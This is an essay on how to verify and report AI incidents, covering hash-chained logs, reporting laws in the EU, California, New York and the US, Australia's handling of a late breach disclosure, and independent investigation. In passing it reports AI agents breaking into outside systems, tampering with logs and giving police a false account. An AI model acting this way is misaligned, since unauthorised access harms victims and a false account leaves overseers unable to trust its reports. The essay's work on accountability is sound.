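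ChatGPT and several other chatbots let users share a link to a copy of a conversation on the provider's website, where a stranger can read it without having to trust the user. The copy shows that the provider holds those words, but it may leave out standing instructions that the user gave the model elsewhere, and the provider or the user can delete it. It may include an agent's message about deleting a file, but it can't show that the file is gone. Agents that companies build on a provider's model often don't offer such links.

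For logs, the best-tested method is to make them append-only, so that people can add entries but can't secretly change old ones. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone altered an entry from Tuesday, its hash would change and no longer match the one recorded in the next entry. The log's owner could still hide the change by rewriting every later entry. Lodging the latest hash with an outside party every hour would expose the rewrite, because the new log would not match the hashes already lodged.

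A variant arranges the hashes in a tree, which lets the owner prove that one entry belongs to the log without revealing the others. A company could confirm that its log contains a dangerous command without exposing its customers' other conversations. In a log of a million entries, the proof needs only about 20 hashes.

Websites already depend on this technique. Major browsers require the certificates that identify secure sites to appear in public append-only logs, where outsiders can spot false ones. Using the technique for AI agents is still mostly a proposal. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend an auditable chain of records linking an agent's data, decisions and actions, with an entry each time one agent hands work to another. From December 2027, the EU will require automatic logs for high-risk AI systems in fields such as infrastructure and employment, but a log can meet that requirement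 without an outside timestamp.

An append-only log can be incomplete even when its hashes are intact, because an event that nobody recorded leaves no gap in them. The program that writes the log has to run where the agent cannot reach it, because an agent may try to tamper with the log, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. An agent's own account cannot replace this log, because a model can produce a fluent but false account, as an Anthropic model did when it told the Philadelphia police that it remembered seeing someone.

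The victim's records can reveal omissions in the developer's log. If an agent breaks into a company, the developer's log should show the agent's requests leaving at the same times as the company's log shows them arriving, with the same contents. Either company could copy the other's entries once they start talking. A match is much stronger evidence if both lodged hashes of their logs before then, because neither could have changed its log to fit the other's.

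### A transcript that a stranger can check

Imagine the manager of a small clinic posts a transcript in which an AI agent, told to free up storage space, deletes the clinic's backups against instructions. The provider has not commented. The table lists evidence that could persuade a stranger, from strongest to weakest.

| Evidence | What could still be wrong | Availability in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
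| Matching logs from the AI provider and the backup company, with hashes lodged before the dispute | The manager may have secretly ordered the deletion | Both companies probably keep logs, but lodging hashes is mostly a proposal |
| The provider confirms the conversation and the agent's commands | The files may have been copies made for a stunt | Possible now if the provider agrees and still has the log |
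| The backup company confirms the deletion | A person may have used the agent's password | Possible now |
| A shared link on the provider's website | Hidden instructions, or a deletion that never took place | In use for many chatbots, but less often for agents |
| A saved transcript with an outside timestamp from the same day | The manager may have forged it that day | In use, but unfamiliar to most people |
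| A signed photograph of the screen | The manager may have edited the page first | In use on some phones and cameras |
| A screenshot or pasted text | Anyone could have typed it | Universal |

The order of the middle rows depends on what the stranger doubts. Someone who accepts that the backups are gone but suspects a person was responsible would learn more from the provider, and someone who thinks nothing happened would learn more from the backup company.

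The manager should collect the evidence in a different order. Getting a shared link and a timestamp takes minutes, and it is worth doing before anyone disputes the story. The logs matter more, but the manager doesn't control them, and companies routinely delete old ones. The manager should therefore ask both companies to preserve their logs before asking what the logs contain.

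## Reporting duties and independent investigation

The clinic's manager can ask a company to preserve its logs but can't force it to. A government can, if the law gives it that power, and it can also make companies report incidents that no outsider has noticed. An official report is easier to believe than a stranger's message because the recipient knows who sent it and the sender may face punishment for lying. An investigator may also be able to inspect the original systems instead of judging copies.

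Larger penalties deter more lying. If a lie would gain a company G, and an investigator would expose it with probability q and impose a fine F, lying pays whenever G is greater than qF. California can fine a large AI developer up to $1 million for violating its AI safety law. With an even chance of exposure, that fine deters only lies worth less than $500,000, which is very little to such a company. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for giving regulators misleading information. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that fine would deter lies worth less than €300 million at the same odds.

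A duty to report also makes a company's silence more informative. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a company has had a certain kind of incident. If companies report only 20% of such incidents, hearing nothing lowers the chance to about 8%. If a legal duty leads them to report 90%, hearing nothing lowers it to about 1%, so a regulator can dismiss a rumour with more confidence. But if the duty doesn't cover that kind of incident, people may wrongly treat the lack of a report as evidence against a genuine leak.

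### The rules in December 2026

In July 2025, only China and the EU required companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. Several American states have since passed their own laws.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | What they report | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | Only what the company or officials choose to reveal |
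| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days | Only what the company or officials choose to reveal |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier (most advanced) models, to the state's emergency office | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | An anonymized annual summary, from 2027 |
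| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers, to a new state office | Nearly the same as in California | 72 hours | The office's annual reports |
| White House statement, October 2026 | All AI companies, to the government and those affected | Incidents involving their models | "Immediately" | Whatever the company publishes |

According to DLA Piper (2025), the EU's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The break-in at Hugging Face does not clearly fit this definition. The European Commission has said that cybersecurity breaches count, but *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that this guidance isn't binding. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident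 Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) considers the attack reportable but warns that future incidents may not be.

OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office anyway. The Commission has made reporting easier by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents about their agents' break-ins, but the office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The office has had enforcement powers since August, including the power to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The public learned of the requests from a commissioner's speech and may never see the companies' answers because the Act protects confidential business information.

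Article 73 of the EU AI Act creates a duty to notify national authorities of serious incidents involving high-risk systems, such as those that companies use to hire staff (Latham & Watkins, *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, 2025). The duty probably has little practical effect yet, because the EU has postponed the main rules for most of these systems to December 2027 (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026).

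California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow too. Losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. California officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. New York and Illinois, whose laws take effect in January, shorten the deadline to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition. Fischer and Presta conclude that no escape by an AI agent has clearly met that definition.

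GovAI, a British and American research group, notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, victims, government testers and the companies' own announcements, even though several jurisdictions already imposed reporting duties. It recommends extending those duties to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use.

### The federal position in the United States

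The Trump administration's framework for overseeing the most powerful models had no process for reporting incidents publicly, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*. Officials showed companies the final text in early August but did not let them photograph it, so the companies had to rely on memory. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in late September six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

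The administration's tone changed on 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted visa applications to the State Department. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new task force on AI, said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that this was "not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) published the full statement and noted that it did not explain how the government would enforce the requirement or punish companies that ignored it. The statement also does not define "incidents". No federal law clearly requires such reports, so a company that stayed silent would risk the government's anger but might not be breaking any law. A company that knowingly lied in a report could be prosecuted, because false statements to federal officials are a crime even when the report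 is voluntary.

A week later, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defined a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise its operator's rules or safeguards. Unlike California's law, the definition doesn't require that anyone be hurt or that anyone outside the company be affected. It excludes actions that an attacker caused by giving the agent hidden instructions. Whether an incident qualifies can therefore depend on a disputed fact. In the attack on Scott Shambaugh, for instance, the only direct evidence that nobody had told the agent to write the post was the word of its anonymous owner.

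The agencies' ten practices include collecting and keeping evidence, notifying the government and sharing information publicly, but all are voluntary. Another difficulty, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, is that a candid report of what engineers knew and when could help someone suing or prosecuting the company. GovAI suggests trying "safe harbor" arrangements, which give some legal protection to companies that report early and honestly. The White House task force has urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Such protection should bring in more reports, but the public may trust them less if companies seem to be reporting in exchange for leniency.

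According to *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026), the Justice Department told companies in early December that existing criminal law applies to AI but that the department would not act as a "general regulator". The six companies in the September accord have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

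### What the late report to Australia did to trust

OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare statistics portal on 18 June (19 June in Australia). The company had documented the breach by 12 August, 55 days later, and told Services Australia on 10 September, after another 29 days. If New York's 72-hour rule had applied, OpenAI would have had to report by about 15 August. The rule would not have shortened the first 55 days, because the 72 hours start only when the company becomes aware of an incident. Similarly, 72 days of the 81-day delay over the false tip to the Philadelphia police passed before Anthropic noticed. A reporting deadline therefore needs to come with a duty to monitor, because otherwise a company that looks less carefully for incidents will have fewer to report.

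According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), OpenAI said it had meant to finish investigating before it briefed the agencies. It now accepts that it should have told them earlier what it had found so far. The explanation is plausible, but a company hoping to avoid embarrassment would have behaved in much the same way. It also didn't help that Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had not mentioned the breach when they met earlier in September.

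Australian leaders objected more to the delay than to the damage. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reported that Marles called the delay "utterly unacceptable" but the impact "relatively minor", since the agent had reached aggregated statistics and no individual's medical data. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said disclosure had taken "way too long", according to Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026). Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reported that Albanese described the company as constructive and open after it apologised.

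Relations with the company therefore recovered somewhat, but the government no longer wanted to depend on its goodwill. In November it announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on companies that failed to report cybersecurity incidents rapidly or refused independent checks of their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government's decision that it needed a law is the clearest sign of lost trust, as no one seems to have measured how the delay affected the Australian public's trust.

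Late disclosure also makes a report harder to check. Organizations often keep detailed logs for only a few weeks or months, so a victim that learns of a break-in months later may have to rely on the reporting company's records, with no evidence of its own to contradict them.

The government was slow too. Services Australia did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September, 12 days after the company emailed to offer a briefing. Information Age reported that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. The government then commissioned a review and accepted all 18 of its recommendations, including one to consider mandatory reporting with deadlines. But it published only the recommendations, not the findings behind them (Bot Mutiny, *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach*, 2026). Albanese suggested that national security was the reason.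 That may be right, but without the findings, Australians have to take the official account on trust.

### How public databases handle doubtful reports

People who can't see official reports often turn to public databases, which have much looser entry requirements. Anyone can send the AI Incident Database a link to a published account of an incident. Its editors decide whether the event fits the database's definition of one and group the account with others about the same event. They don't normally examine original files or logs. The definition includes alleged harms, so an entry doesn't mean the editors have confirmed the event. They signal doubt with words such as "alleged" before a developer's name and "purported" or "reportedly" in a title. An entry can also record what remains unconfirmed, as the one on Meta's Muse Spark did.

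The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor relies mainly on software that scans news articles from around the world, picks out those that seem to describe AI incidents and groups them by event. The monitor therefore leaves verification to the news outlets. If 50 outlets rewrite the same press release, it may list 50 articles that all depend on one source, and a reader who treats the number of articles as a measure of certainty will be misled.

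Neither database appears to have a standard label for an incident whose evidence may be forged. "Alleged" could mean that nobody knows whether the event happened, whether the screenshot is authentic or whether an AI system was responsible. Separate labels for these three doubts would help readers, and editors could often assign them using the articles they already have. Editors could also keep an exposed hoax in the database without readers mistaking it for the incident it described. The delivery-app hoax, for example, was a real case of someone using AI to deceive journalists.

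### Flooding a reporting channel

A forger can disable a reporting channel without deceiving anyone. Suppose a team can check 20 reports a day. If it receives one genuine report and 19 fakes, it checks them all and finds the genuine one. If the fakes increase to 199 and the team picks reports at random, the genuine one has only a 10% chance of being checked that day. A quick filter that lets through 90% of genuine reports and 10% of fakes would raise that chance to about 87%. But if AI makes the fakes good enough for half of them to pass the filter, the chance falls to 18%.

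Curl, a free program for transferring data, runs on billions of devices. In 2019 the project began paying people who reported security flaws, and it paid more than $100,000 in total for 87 confirmed flaws. In July 2025 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimated that about 20% of that year's reports were AI "slop", confident descriptions of flaws that did not exist, and that only about 5% of all reports had identified a real flaw. Volunteers spent hours ruling out each false report. In January 2026, seven reports arrived within 16 hours, and none described a security flaw. Stenberg ended the rewards at the end of that month, hoping to remove the incentive to send unchecked reports.

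People had also already used AI to send curl useful reports. In September 2025, the researcher Joshua Rogers sent a long list of possible bugs he had found with AI tools, which led to about 50 fixes. By spring 2026, Stenberg was writing that the slop had almost disappeared and that good reports, nearly all made with AI's help, were arriving faster than ever. The end of the rewards may have helped, but better tools probably mattered too. The volunteers were still overworked because they had to fix the real flaws as well as reply to the reports. So a channel that has solved the problem of fake reports can still be too slow for an urgent warning.

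Honest companies could overload a regulator in the same way. If a duty to report near misses produced 20,000 reports a year, and an analyst spent two hours on each, the regulator would need more than 20 full-time analysts just to read them. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that companies score incidents by severity, which would let a regulator read the worst first. But a company would then have some control over how soon the regulator looked at its mistakes.

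Emergency services are the least able to filter out suspect reports, because someone could die if they ignore a genuine call. Alan Filion, a California teenager, pleaded guilty in 2024 after making more than 375 hoax calls and threats over about a year and a half. Many of them sent armed police to schools, homes and places of worship. Journalists had linked some of the calls to an online service that used a computer-generated voice. Someone with a current voice model could make as many calls in an afternoon, and dispatchers would still have to answer them.

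Checking senders in advance protects a reporting channel better than judging each message on arrival. A regulator could give every AI developer an authenticated account and a telephone number that is answered at night, and read developers' reports first. OpenAI's email would then not have sat in a public inbox. But members of the public would wait longer, including the victims and witnesses whose reports a company has the least interest in passing on. California's emergency office has to accept reports from both developers and the public, so it will need a way to keep reports from the public from waiting too long.

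### Why people believe air-accident investigators

Airlines and aircraft makers can lose billions over the cause of a crash, yet most people accept what investigators find. Under Annex 13 to the 1944 Chicago Convention, an international agreement, the country where the aircraft crashed normally leads the investigation. The countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft can each send a representative, so if one of those governments suspects a cover-up, its own expert can take part. The investigation's sole purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, and investigators are supposed to publish a final report within a year if possible.

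In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board is independent of the Federal Aviation Administration, the regulator whose mistakes may have contributed to a crash. The board can seize wreckage, and it reads the flight recorders in its own laboratory. Manufacturers and airlines assist because they know the aircraft best, but they don't write the conclusions, and their lawyers can't take part. The board publishes the factual evidence so that outsiders can check its reasoning. People suing for damages can't use its conclusions in court, so the companies risk less by being candid.

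These arrangements don't always produce agreement. In 1999, EgyptAir Flight 990 crashed into the Atlantic, killing 217 people. The American board concluded that the relief first officer's actions at the controls had caused the crash. Egypt's investigators rejected this and suggested a mechanical failure. Both sides had heard the same cockpit recording and neither called it a forgery, so they disagreed only about what it meant.

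The outside researchers who reviewed the Hugging Face attack had no such powers. They depended on OpenAI's invitation and examined only part of the incident. GovAI says these limits left important questions unanswered and recommends requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The auditors that the six companies have agreed to hire may have longer and wider access, but an auditor that a company chooses and pays is in a weaker position than an investigator with a legal right to enter.

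AI has no equivalent of the flight recorder, which must record a standard list of measurements and survive a crash. Each developer decides which agent logs to keep and for how long, and GovAI wants regulators to set these rules instead. Signed logs would also help, but only if investigators could establish that they were complete. A more basic difference is that AI incidents can stay hidden, while an airliner crash cannot. Three companies did not know that Anthropic's models had broken into their systems until Anthropic told them.

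AI investigators could have one advantage over air accident investigators, because they could rerun the model involved in an incident if the developer had kept it along with its instructions and tools. They would need to do so many times. In the British AI Security Institute's tests, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. At that rate, a single rerun would have a 92% chance of showing nothing wrong, while 50 independent reruns would have a 99% chance of showing the behaviour at least once. A sceptic from a rival company or government could watch the reruns, which might be more convincing than any log.

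### Whistleblowers

A company's employee may be the only person willing to report an incident, but they may lose their career if they give their name, and an anonymous report may not be believed. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies for a way to raise concerns anonymously. All the signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. Fakes make anonymous reporting harder, because a journalist who fears a hoax has more reason to insist on a name.

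An intermediary can solve part of this problem by learning who the person is and telling nobody else. Aviation has worked this way since 1976. Pilots and controllers send reports of unsafe events to NASA, which can call them with questions before it removes their names and stores the reports. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents. The regulator never learns who reported, but NASA can check that the reporter exists and seems to know the job. NASA does not investigate whether each report is true.

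California's SB 53 forbids developers from punishing employees who work on catastrophic risks for reporting certain dangers to the authorities. It also requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel and to update the reporter every month. The law leaves out many other people who might notice an incident, such as an engineer in another department. In November 2025, the EU's AI Office opened an encrypted channel that lets it exchange messages with informants without learning who they are. Officials can use it to ask questions that a hoaxer would struggle to answer, though a good language model would now make answering them easier.

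Ring signatures offer another way to combine anonymity with credibility. *How to Leak a Secret* (2001), by Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Yael Tauman, describes how they prove that one member of a group signed a message without revealing which one. An engineer could combine her own private key with the public keys of 200 colleagues, without their agreement or knowledge, and a journalist could confirm that one of the 201 had signed. This would have stopped the delivery-app hoaxer, who had no employee's key. But the method works only if employees already have keys that outsiders can recognize, and it confirms only where the writer works, so the story could still be false. The contents may also identify the engineer if only three people knew about the incident.

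Informants would have less to prove if an investigator could enter the company and inspect its systems. Log entries are easy to forge, and the company can deny that a leaked one is real. But if the informant can name the machine that recorded the entry and the date, an investigator with the power to demand the original doesn't have to authenticate the leaked copy. The investigator should request a month of records from several machines, rather than the single entry, so that the request doesn't reveal the informant.
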